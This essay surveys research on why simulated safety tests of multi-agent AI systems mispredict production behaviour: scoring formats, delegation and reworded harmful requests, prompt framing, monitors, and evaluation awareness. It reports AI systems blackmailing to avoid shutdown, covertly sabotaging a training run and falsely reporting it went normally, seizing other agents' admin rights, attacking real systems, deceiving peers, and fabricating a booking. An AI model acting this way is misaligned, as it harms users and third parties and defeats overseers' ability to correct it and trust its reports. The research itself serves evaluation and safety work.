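The wording inside a scaffold can matter more than its structure. In another preregistered experiment, a chain of calls with neutral wording left Mistral Large's score on the bias questions almost unchanged, at 89.3% compared with 88.7%. A chain that insistently told the model to look for bias cut the score to 66.7%, because the model overturned correct answers. A similar chain about misconceptions raised DeepSeek's truthfulness score from 79.7% to 91.7%. An evaluator who copies the structure of a production scaffold but writes new prompts for it may therefore get a score that is too high or too low.

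### Gaps that come from the scoring

Gringras also asked five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The scores below show the share of safe answers, or of correct answers for the control.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not simply agreeing with the user | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| Avoiding social bias | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 points |
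| Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point |

An evaluator who compared a multiple-choice benchmark with free-text answers from production could therefore find a 16-point gap in bias even if the model and the questions were the same. The format can also change which model looks safer. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 resisted agreeing with the user more often than Opus 4.6 (57.1% compared with 42.1%), but on open questions it did so less often (60.0% compared with 75.0%).

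Ordinary programming errors can also create false gaps. An error in Gringras's text-matching code once produced a false 48-point gap in factual accuracy. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers next to their scores, which is an easy check to run on any surprising gap.

Even with more realistic tools, an agent's measured safety can depend on how its runs are scored. *OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 356 office tasks in a closed environment with a real browser, command line and file system, and with coworkers played by language models. A script checked for damage at the end of each run, such as a deleted file, and a judge model read the transcript. The judge found unsafe behaviour in 72.7% of the relevant o3-mini runs, the highest rate of the seven models, while the script found it in 32.3%, the lowest. GPT-5 had the highest rate according to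 the script (52.2%) but the third lowest according to the judge (52.6%).

Part of the reason is that the judge also counts failed attempts, while the script counts only completed damage, so a clumsy agent scores much better with the script. Both measures can be useful, but if the insurer counted attempted leaks in its simulation and completed leaks in its pilot, the gap would partly reflect the difference in definitions.

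### Rewording, planning and approval

In many teams, a planner agent writes the steps and an executor agent carries them out. If such a team complies with more harmful requests than a single model does, the tester has to find out which part of the arrangement is responsible. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses five conditions to do this. Each of its 30 harmful requests has an open version and a version disguised as routine work. For example, "Print STRIPE_KEY", which asks for the secret key to a payment account, became "Validate Stripe credential mount". Some executors also received a system prompt saying that the planner had "validated and approved" the task.

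The table shows how often two of the executors complied when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the planner:

| Request | Planner | Executor told of approval | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No | No | 43.3% | 8.9% |
| Reworded | No | No | 64.4% | 23.3% |
| Reworded | Yes | No | 41.1% | 27.8% |
| Open | Yes | Yes | 31.1% | 37.8% |
| Reworded | Yes | Yes | 43.3% | 38.9% |

Subtracting one row from another gives the effect of a single change. For GPT-4o-mini, rewording the requests added 21 points, the planner removed 23, and the claim of approval added 2. These effects cancel out, so comparing only the top and bottom rows would show no difference. For Gemini, the same three changes added 14, 4 and 11 points. Gemini was the safest of four executors when tested alone, but it complied with 75.6% of the reworded requests when Gemini was also the planner.

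The size of each effect depends on the order in which the changes are made. Rewording added 14 points to Gemini's compliance when there was no planner, but only 1 point when there was a planner and a claim of approval. This is probably because the planner already turns an openly harmful request into routine-looking steps, so rewording the request to disguise it adds little.

The paper attributes the planner's protective effect on GPT-4o-mini mainly to refusals, but its counts don't support this for reworded requests. As the planner, Claude Haiku refused 46.7% of the open requests but only 8.9% of the reworded ones, so refusals can account for at most 9 points of the 23-point drop in compliance. When a second copy of GPT-4o-mini was the planner, it refused 1.1% of the reworded requests, and compliance still fell by 24 points. Something else about receiving a planner's text must have made the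 executor less compliant, but the experiment wasn't designed to identify it.

The refusals probably did help with open requests. GPT-4o-mini complied 6.3% of the time after the planner refused and 78.6% of the time after the planner wrote steps. Writing steps may not have made the requests more dangerous, though, because planners tend to let through milder requests, which the executor would have been more likely to accept anyway.

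The claim of approval is only one sentence in a system prompt, so it is easy to leave out of a simulation. In a separate test, telling the executor to evaluate the plan independently cut compliance from 60% to 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and from 60% to 23.3% for DeepSeek. Neutral wording with no claim of approval raised GPT-4o-mini's compliance to 70%. Telling the executor to check the plan therefore seems to matter more than removing the claim that somebody else has checked it.

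These numbers are rough. With 30 scenarios, none of the separate effects remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. When Liu, Wang and colleagues added 84 scenarios from other benchmarks, the rewording effect persisted for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini (16 points each) and DeepSeek (24 points), but was practically zero for Claude. The measured compliance rate also depended heavily on the judge. One judge model classified 47.7% of GPT-4o-mini's answers as compliant, and another classified 19.5% of the same answers as compliant.

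A more basic problem is that the executors had no tools, so compliance meant writing that they had done something or explaining how to do it. "Process vendor payment per invoice" looks like a normal request to an agent that can't look up the invoice, but a deployed agent could open it and see that the payment goes to a fraudster. The experiment shows that a request's wording and framing can change a model's willingness to comply, but we can't use it to predict how often a fraudulent payment would go through.

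### The same design in a browser and in code

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, did give their agents tools. They took three collections of harmful tasks, for a web browser, for writing code and for operating a desktop computer, and ran them with 13 arrangements of agents. The table shows how often GPT-4o completed the harmful task in four of these:

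| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Planner and one executor, reporting after every step | 3.0% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Planner and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Planner and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |

When an executor reported back after every step, there was less harm in the browser and much more in code. The browser decrease was seven tasks out of 100 and could be chance, but the difference between the two effects is too large to be chance. The reversal is clearer when comparing how agents are connected. Four specialists under a central planner completed 31% of the harmful browser tasks, compared with 16% when each agent passed its output to the next in a chain. For code, the central planner was safer, with 17.5% of harmful tasks completed compared with 42.5% for the chain. An insurer therefore can't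 assume that a design that proved safe for browsing will be safe for processing claims.

In the browser, refusals at the planning stage fell from 75% with one agent to 40% with two specialists. Giving a model the job of delegating work apparently made it less likely to refuse that work. A common explanation for such results is that specialists see only harmless fragments, such as an instruction to click a button, but this can't fully explain the drop because the planner still read the entire request.

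The team with two specialists completed 95.2% of harmless browser tasks, slightly more than the single agent's 92.9%, but it completed nearly four times as many harmful tasks. Scores on ordinary tasks therefore didn't reveal the increase in harmful completions. The results also depended heavily on the model version. GPT-5.4 completed none of the harmful coding tasks in any arrangement, so the figures for GPT-4o, a much older model, are weak evidence about a team built on a recent one.

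The desktop figures may be low because the agents could do little of anything, since they completed at most 2% of the ordinary desktop tasks. Similarly, in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' tests, 35–49% of tasks ended before the agent reached the risky part, often because it couldn't log in or find a file. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unsafely in 49% of the tasks where it reached that part, which is about 30% of all tasks. If production logins worked every time, the overall rate could rise towards 49% without any change to the model.

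How a team divides information also matters. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, for example in hiring. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups built on most of the Claude models were right only 17–36% of the time, although those built on Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time. If the insurer's medical and fraud agents see different parts of a file in production, a test that gives both the whole file would hide this weakness.

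### Invented patients and real ones

The documents that agents read can reverse the effect of a safety measure. In a 2026 study of multi-agent systems for clinical use, Sharma added four sets of safety instructions to the prompts of four models and measured "emergent misinformation". *AI teams in hospitals may turn risky, says study*, an article in The Pioneer on an earlier preprint by Sharma, describes this as clinical recommendations that appear when AI systems work together but not in their individual outputs.

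Instructions based on World Health Organization guidance cut GPT-4o-mini's misinformation rate by 48% on invented case descriptions. The same instructions raised the rate on summaries from two databases of real intensive-care records, by 32.4% on 200 summaries from MIMIC-IV and by 41.6% on 200 from eICU. A hospital that relied on the invented cases would have wrongly expected the instructions to reduce misinformation.

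On MIMIC-IV, the instructions also raised the rate by 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 8.6% for GPT-OSS-120b, but produced no significant change for Llama 4. No set of instructions significantly reduced the rate in any of the six comparisons using real records.

GPT-4o-mini's reversal recurred in a second database, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is still unclear. Sharma tested whether longer outputs could explain it and found no support for this. Intensive-care patients are sicker than most, which probably gives a team of agents more treatments to suggest, so the reversal may have as much to do with the kind of case as with whether the patient is real. Although AI evaluators in the earlier preprint rated 70–87% of the additions as dangerous, a new recommendation isn't necessarily wrong. Sharma worked alone and declared a competing interest as the developer of one of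 the four instruction sets, though that set did no better on real records.

Researchers at Mount Sinai found that language models' acceptance of false medical claims also varies with where the claims appear. ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that the models accepted 46.1% of fabricated details inserted into real hospital notes, but only 8.9% of misinformation from social media. The claims differed too, so the source of the text may not explain the whole difference. Still, an evaluator who tested a hospital's agents with social-media myths would greatly underestimate how often they accept false details in hospital notes.

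The insurer can deal with this mismatch more easily than most, since it already has thousands of real claims. It can change the names in those claims and run them through the test system, although it will have to simulate the results of any tool calls.

### Real tools and lasting memory

Tool faults and memory are harder to copy in a simulation, because a designer has to know about a fault before adding it. Shapira and colleagues let twenty researchers attack a group of agents for two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to chat services, files and scheduled jobs. OpenClaw keeps an agent's instructions and memories in text files, loads the main ones on every turn, and lets the agent rewrite them. After two weeks of conversations, an agent may therefore be following different instructions from those it started with.

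The case of the disabled email client shows how several features of a configuration can combine. A researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting its whole email account, asked the researcher to confirm, and went ahead after the researcher approved. With a delete tool, it might have deleted only the message. If the agent had accepted such orders only from its owner, or had lacked permission to change its own software, the reset could not have happened.

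Another failure appeared only because the agents kept running. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had said when it should stop. Its owner spent several days rewording the instructions to fix this. A simulation that delivers one email and scores one reply would not have revealed the problem.

Shapira and colleagues state that they did not aim to estimate failure rates, and they could not have done so with this design. The researchers chose their own attacks and changed them as they went, so there is no fixed set of attempts to divide the failures by. The configuration was also unusually permissive. OpenClaw's security advice is to keep untrusted people away from an agent's chat channels, but the researchers invited them in and gave the agents unrestricted use of the command line. The software also changed halfway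 through, when an update repaired the failing scheduled jobs. An owner who follows the security advice therefore can't infer from the study how likely these failures are.

### A conflict rebuilt from deployment

Anthropic instead started from a behaviour it had seen in real deployments and built a controlled version, in which three agents had to convert the same software into different languages. Each agent worked from its own virtual machine on a program that ran on a fourth, shared one. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

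The outcome depended heavily on the model version. Nearly all runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or were still unsettled after four hours. The agents' permissions made the lockouts possible. One Mythos Preview agent, which had full control of the machine, reasoned that it could take away the others' administrative rights: "Since I have root, I could revoke u2 and u3's sudo access".

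The length of the runs also affected the result. With Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, most conflicts settled within two hours. In some Mythos runs, an agent won by force but later reversed this and agreed to a truce, so a test that stopped in between would have recorded a lockout. Other agents might behave well for the first hour and cause trouble in the third, which is one reason researchers build simulated societies that run for days.

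Because Anthropic repeated the same scenario many times, its rates are fairly precise. A truce in 98% of 120 runs has a 95% interval of about 94–99.5%. However, this rate applies only once three copies of a model have contradictory orders and full control of the same machine. To predict incidents in production, an evaluator has to multiply the rate by how often agents get into that situation, which Anthropic doesn't report. If it happened in one of every 1,000 shifts at the insurer and led to a lockout 40% of the time, there would be four lockouts in 10,000 shifts. The insurer would have to use its own records to estimate how often the situation arises. A scenario based on a real event is known to be possible, but it may be as rare as an invented one.

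### What to match first

This checklist is ordered by the strength of evidence for an effect, with features that had large effects in controlled comparisons at the top. A feature near the bottom may still matter a great deal in a particular deployment.

| Feature | What to copy from production | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Answer format and scoring | The form of the answers, the definition of an incident and the judge | Differences of 5.7–19.6 points on identical questions (Gringras) |
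| 2. Model version | The exact version of every agent, including counterparts | Correct group decisions ranged from 17% to about 85% (Anthropic) |
| 3. Delegation | Who splits up the work, who carries it out and what each agent sees | Harmful browser tasks rose from 10% to 38%, with different effects in other environments (Hagag and colleagues) |
| 4. Prompts | The full text, including what agents are told about earlier checks | A 22-point fall in one model's bias score (Gringras), and compliance down from 60% to 13.3% (Liu, Wang and colleagues) |
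| 5. Input data | Real records with names changed | A benefit on invented cases that became a harm on real ones, in one study (Sharma) |
| 6. Length of run | A full production shift, or long enough for outcomes to settle | Some lockouts later became truces (Anthropic) |
| 7. Tool behaviour | Missing functions, errors, delays and login problems | 35–49% of tasks ended before the risky part (Vijayvargiya and colleagues) |
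| 8. Memory | What agents have accumulated, and who can read or change it | Small, inconsistent effects of sharing memory (Hagag and colleagues), and individual cases (Shapira and colleagues) |
| 9. Permissions | The exact rights of each agent | Individual cases only, but permissions are easy to copy and limit the damage an agent can do |

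## Agents that treat a test as a test, or the real world as one

A feature that differs from production can distort a test in two ways. A simulated mail server that never fails gives the insurer's claims agent fewer chances to make mistakes, and may also reveal to the agent that the server is fake. If the agent acts differently as a result, the measured incident rate changes even though its instructions and tools are the same.

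Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. A scripted agent can't have it because it follows the same script either way. A scripted garage, for example, sends the same invoices whether or not the claims are real. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a broad definition, which counts an agent as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on anything that correlates with being in a test, such as unusually clean data. Such an agent may just handle clean data differently, or it may use the clue to behave well only when somebody is checking. More varied data should help with the first kind of agent, but the second may find another clue.

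The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that some clues to a test come from the environment and others from the task itself. Better files and tools can remove clues in the environment. Clues in the task are harder to remove because many of the most dangerous situations involve responsibilities that people probably don't give to AI agents yet, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test. The insurer can avoid this problem more easily because handling a claim is an ordinary job.

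A model's output doesn't always show that it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined distinguished tests from deployment somewhere in their internal activity. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model had so often written that it was in a test.

### Why the error can go either way

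An agent that suspects it is being tested may become more careful, which makes it look safer in simulation than it would be in production. It may instead act out the story it thinks the test has set up, or become reckless because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In one of Anthropic's training exercises, Claude Mythos 5 noted that using a colleague's credit card without clear permission might be financial misuse, then used it anyway, reasoning that it was only in a sandbox. The model was right about the sandbox, but an evaluator would still want to know whether it would do the same with a real card.

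A simple formula shows what determines the direction of the error. Let q be the share of agents that believe they are in a test during the simulation, and q′ the share that believe it in production. Let a be the incident rate among agents with this belief, and b the rate among the others. If the belief has the same effect in both settings and nothing else differs, the simulated rate is qa + (1 − q)b and the real rate is q′a + (1 − q′)b. Subtracting gives

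gap = (q − q′)(a − b)

Suppose 40% of the insurer's simulated agents suspect a test, 5% of its production agents do, and agents that don't suspect one leak in 5% of shifts. If suspicion makes agents careful, so that they leak in only 1% of shifts, the simulation understates the leak rate by 1.4 percentage points. If it makes them careless and they leak in 20%, the simulation overstates the rate by 5.25 points. The evaluator can't know whether the simulated rate is too low or too high without measuring how suspicion affects behaviour, and the effect may differ between models.

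### Blackmail, sabotage and suspicion

In 2025, Anthropic reported experiments on what it called agentic misalignment. Models from several companies acted as agents in invented situations, and some blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. One way to check whether a model took its situation seriously is to compare the blackmail rate in runs where it described the scenario as real with the rate in runs where it described it as a test.

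The July 2026 update allows this kind of comparison for sabotage. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents a scenario and plays the people and software that another model deals with. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI laboratory and objected to a planned training run, but its colleagues overruled it. In one simulation of this scenario, it secretly replaced the approved data with zeros and reported that the training had gone normally.

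Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Only one of the other 11 models did so, in a single run. Gemini also remarked in 12 runs that the scenario might be a test, more often than any other model did. It sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). The 95% interval for this difference is about −30 to +45 percentage points, so the experiment gives almost no evidence on whether suspicion goes with more sabotage or less.

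Even a large difference would have been only a correlation. The model playing the colleagues might write a clumsy message that arouses suspicion and also makes sabotage easier. An agent might also call the scenario a test as an excuse for something it was already going to do. To show that the belief affects behavior, an evaluator has to change only the belief. The evaluator could copy a run up to a certain point, randomly add a clue to each copy that the setting is real or fake, and check that the clues changed what the model believed. The evaluator should then compare the copies by the clue they received, because sorting them by what the model later wrote would again show only a correlation.

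Anthropic researchers have also tried to change the model's belief directly, by suppressing the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness. Lynch and colleagues report that doing this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its blackmail rate in the original scenario from 0% to about 7%. The model would have gotten a perfect score on an ordinary test. But suppressing internal activity can disrupt a model in other ways, so researchers also need to suppress something unrelated for comparison.

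### Twelve tasks in Singapore and Korea

The blackmail and sabotage scenarios may arouse suspicion because they are dramatic. In 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea instead tested routine work, such as welcoming new employees and processing refunds. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes 12 tasks that three agents each attempted ten times in each institute's environment, 720 runs in total. The tests measured whether the agents would mishandle sensitive data while doing their jobs, with no attacker involved. None of the three was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks.

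The institutes tried to make the environments realistic by using widely adopted tool connections, leaving irrelevant files among the relevant ones, adjusting dates to fit the story and disguising local web addresses. Agents rarely said they were in a simulation, and did so in only one task, booking a flight through a website. After the website rejected a card, one agent called it a test or demo site and looked for a test payment button. Another agent couldn't open the site, so it decided to make up the reservation details and add the flights to the calendar.

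An agent that only pretends to make a booking may never reach the point where it could leak the passenger's card number. Baek and colleagues therefore marked a safety criterion as "not applicable" when the agent hadn't taken the step it concerned, and left it out of the safety score. Counting such runs as safe would have made pretending look like good data handling.

The simulated users were also unreliable. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the language model playing the user started acting as the assistant. In one, the agent reported that it had arranged a meeting, and its supposed boss replied by offering to arrange the meeting and asking where the notes were. Most of these conversations recovered within a few turns, with no apparent effect on the scores. In a more damaging case, an agent said that it couldn't verify a booking, and the simulated user invented a confirmation number, flight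 times and a price. Giving the user model more background information mostly fixed such inventions. When a simulated customer suddenly offers technical support, it misleads the agent and also gives it a strong clue that the customer isn't real.

Evaluation awareness probably wasn't the main source of error in this study. On the same six Singaporean tasks, one agent completed 58.3% of runs correctly and safely in Singapore's environment but only 35.0% in Korea's. The two institutes had agreed on the tasks and scoring criteria, so apart from chance, the 23-point difference came largely from how they built their simulations.

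### Real systems taken for simulated ones

The opposite mistake is to treat the real world as a test. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems, probably all belonging to security companies that check new software, installed it. The model used login details from one of these systems to enter a company's database.

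In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models appeared to think their targets were simulated. Anthropic revised this account in September, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from that model's incident, one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

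Anthropic then edited the transcripts and let the models continue from there, which is close to the experiment needed to show cause:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Stronger signs that the systems were real | It said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but still acted outside the test environment in about 45% |
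| Mythos 5 | A line stating plainly that the target was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
| Internal research model | A real company's details made to look fictitious | It backed off in 0% of replays, down from 5.5% |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | It backed off in 100% of replays |
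| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It acted against the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It acted against the target in 23% of replays |

Changing the evidence about whether the situation was real had little effect on Mythos 5 until that evidence became unmistakable. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part, so information about permission affected its behaviour much more. An evaluator who asked only "does the model think this is a test?" would have missed the assumption behind Opus 4.7's behaviour.

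These replays don't measure how often such incidents happen in production. They began partway through an attack, and the models may have continued partly because they had already started. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to attack only the systems named in its task, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it took three turns in between. A short test that puts the rules just before the decision could therefore make a model look much more obedient than it would be after hours of work.

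An agent can take unauthorised actions on the live internet even without a misconfigured network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Mythos 5 did so after the UK institute had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic suggests that training may contribute to the mistake, because many training exercises take place in simulations and models may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In the formula above, this mistake makes q′ greater than zero. If production agents often mistake real customers for invented ones, a test can mispredict their behavior even when the simulated agents don't suspect they are being tested.

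Anthropic also rebuilt the most serious incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the model had described the environment, or at least the people and bots in it, as fake. This time it was correct, so the experiment can't show how often the newer models would cause the same harm on real systems. The model running the scenario was also trying to provoke misconduct, which probably raised all three rates.

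### Making a test harder to recognise

The obvious remedy is a more realistic test, but an evaluator first needs a way to measure realism. One method is to show a model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and ask which looks more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model picks the test transcript. If the model couldn't tell them apart, the win rate would be about 50%.

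Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to raise Petri's realism win rate. Before each step of a test, the model running the scenario drafted several possible messages or tool results. A copy of the model under test criticised them and, after revisions, chose the version that looked most like real use. This raised the realism win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Placing the models in real coding scaffolds such as Claude Code also helped in coding tests. Sonnet's rate rose from 9% to 21%, but the other models' rates reached only 2–3%. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

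So even the improved tests remain easy to recognise, at least for a model asked to look for one. An agent busy with a claim may not be looking. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat unprompted remarks about testing as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, and the ability to pick out a test when asked as probably closer to an upper bound. The true rate could lie almost anywhere between them. The win rate can also reflect differences that have little to do with realism, such as length. When the researchers used the same amount of computation to run much longer tests with several branches, they found more misconduct, but the transcripts they selected were three to five times longer than the originals and usually looked less realistic than the refined ones.

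Greater realism can also change what a test measures. The refined scenarios were less blunt and developed more gradually. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for both Claude models and Gemini but fell for GPT-5.5. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator after it found evidence of wrongdoing and was bluntly ordered to stand down. The refined tests rarely combined such evidence with a blunt order. Sonnet more often went along with harmful requests that looked like routine work. The score changes therefore reflect the different scenarios as well as any effect of reduced suspicion.

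Making a test more realistic can also shift it away from what the evaluator wanted to measure. GPT-5.5's criticisms considered the test's purpose only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, and its tests departed furthest from their instructions. An insurer using this method would have to check that the refined claims still gave the agent a chance to leak something.

### Telling agents different things

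An evaluator can also keep the scenario the same and vary what it tells the agent. In an experiment on whether models' own values bias their answers, *Value Leakage* (2026) added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The note changed the amount of bias. The researchers take this as evidence that hidden suspicion of being tested was not already causing the bias, because a model that already believed it was in a test should not react to being told so. This argument is weaker for a model that was only half convinced, since the note could still change its behaviour.

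The insurer could randomly split its simulated agents into three groups and tell one that the claims are invented, another that they are real, and the third nothing. If all three leaked at the same rate, the insurer would have less reason to worry about evaluation awareness. But the agents may not believe what they are told, and mentioning a behavioural test may also sound like an instruction to be careful. The incidents at Anthropic show why evaluators should check that an agent can't reach real targets before telling it that its targets are simulated.

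Measuring q′ requires production records. An evaluator can apply the same judge to test and production transcripts to compare how often agents say they are in a test, as OpenAI has done. The UK institute also collected transcripts of real deployments, which help separate suspicion caused by an unusual task from suspicion caused by an artificial environment. These counts still miss any suspicion that agents don't put into words.

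Deployment without major incidents can offer some reassurance when evaluation awareness makes test results hard to trust. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that had passed without a major incident. A few weeks of ordinary use are much weaker evidence about rarer failures or about how an agent will behave when given new permissions.

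### One suspicious agent among ten

One agent's suspicion may spread through a group. Suppose each of the insurer's ten agents has a 5% chance of recognising a test, independently of the others. The chance that at least one recognises it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If that agent posts its discovery in the shared channel and the others believe it, the average share of agents that know they are in a test rises from 5% to 40%. If all ten are copies that notice the same clue at the same moment, sharing makes no difference, and the whole team recognises the test in 5% of runs.

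No published experiment seems to measure how often an agent tells its colleagues that they are in a test, or what they do next. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) comes closest. It simulated a company chat in which five agents per run had to divide up work. Two of the five knew that their employees privately refused to work with a certain colleague, and many of these agents gave misleading reasons to hide this. Agents often remarked that they might be in a test, but the study found no large link between such remarks and deception across 350 agents. This is again a correlation, and it doesn't show whether the suspicion spread between agents.

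Anthropic's investigation shows that one model's mistaken belief can influence another. A monitoring model flagged only about 1% of the actions in Mythos 5's transcript because the written reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A colleague's notes could mislead a checking agent on the insurer's team in the same way. To test this, the insurer could run half of its simulations with a message in the shared channel saying that the claims are fake, then compare how often the rest of the team leaks records or approves forged invoices with and without the message.

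## Simulated towns and shops, repeated and compared with live ones

Most of the experiments so far lasted minutes or hours. Some researchers run agents for days in a simulated town, or for a simulated year in a business, so that slow changes can build up. These runs are expensive, and a paper may report only one per condition. A striking result could come from the agents, the rules of the simulated world, or chance, and an evaluator needs to know which before predicting the same result in production.

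### Five towns with different fates

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, put ten agents into a simulated town with more than 40 locations and 120 tools. For fifteen days the agents could talk, write blogs, vote on laws and earn credits, which they needed to recharge their energy. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also punch one another, steal credits and set fire to buildings. Their prompts and tool descriptions called these acts crimes, but reporting one had no effect. The researchers ran five towns with the same roles and starting conditions, and changed only the models:

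| Model | Survivors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No crimes, 58 proposals, and 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes continued for all fifteen days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Frequent violence, and every agent dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, and nobody ever voted |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | 237 violations, 216 of them by two Gemini agents |

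The prompts were the same in every town, so they can't by themselves explain why the Claude and Grok towns differed, but they may explain why there was so much violence at all. Every prompt listed punching, intimidating and hugging people as ways to gain influence, although it added that violence was criminal. One character, Anchor, was told to "manufacture productive conflict" and to use physical confrontations. An insurer's claims agents are unlikely to have instructions like these.

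The peaceful Claude town also had a lot of lying. Its agents begged for credits, claiming they had none left and would shut down when they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages against the town's accounts, compared with 4 in the Grok town. But the Grok town lasted only about four days, so both towns had roughly one a day. A plea sent to five agents was also counted as five lies.

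Akkil and colleagues say they ran each set-up several times with broadly the same outcome, but give figures for only one run of each. This matters most for their claim that agents take on the norms of their neighbours. Kade, a Claude agent, committed no violations in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, after a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Those were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. At that rate, Kade would have a 26% chance of committing none in its 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town, and a higher chance if violations come in bursts, as these did. Kade was plausibly retaliating, but the difference between the two towns could easily be due to chance.

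Grok agents changed much more. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok town and 0.4% in the mixed one. However, the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and Gemini played Anchor and Flora, two of the three characters who had started the fighting in the all-Grok town. The drop may therefore come partly from the change in roles rather than from calmer neighbours.

### Ninety-five runs of a rebuilt town

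For *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town to test their own system for blocking forbidden actions. They ran it 95 times, including 16 pilot runs. They used Grok every time because the Grok town had been the worst.

This was not an exact replication. The original program isn't public, so they reconstructed it from the published prompts, profiles and logs. The original Grok model was no longer available, so they used a newer one, Grok 4.20. Their town had 39 tools. Its main runs lasted two or three days, and energy fell five times as fast as in the original.

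More importantly, the researchers adjusted the rules until the agents behaved like the original Grok agents. All the agents in the first two pilots died from lack of energy, so the researchers added paid work. Before the second study, they raised the reward for crime to the lowest of three levels that produced at least ten crimes a day. The violence in later runs therefore can't independently confirm that Grok agents are violent.

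The repeated runs do show how much depends on chance. In the first study, before raising the reward for crime, the researchers ran the town three times with no enforcement. One run had 33 crimes and seven survivors. The other two had four crimes in total, with two survivors in one and three in the other. A paper based on a single run would have described either a violent town where most residents survived or a fairly peaceful one where most died.

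These runs also cast doubt on the idea that violence destroyed the original Grok town. Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied that town's logs and concluded that its agents had apparently died from lack of energy, not crime. In both towns, some agents died while holding credits they could have spent on recharging. This is the most convincing similarity between the two, because the deaths recurred even though the researchers were trying to prevent them.

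In five runs of the second study, agents could report crimes and a signed record proved every valid report. The rules were identical in all five, but the runs had 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes. Across all the study's conditions, Anchor committed 827 of 917 crimes, so the total depended mostly on what one agent happened to do. The researchers never ran the town without Anchor's instructions to seek conflict, which would have been the simplest way to find out how much of the crime came from the model and how much from the role.

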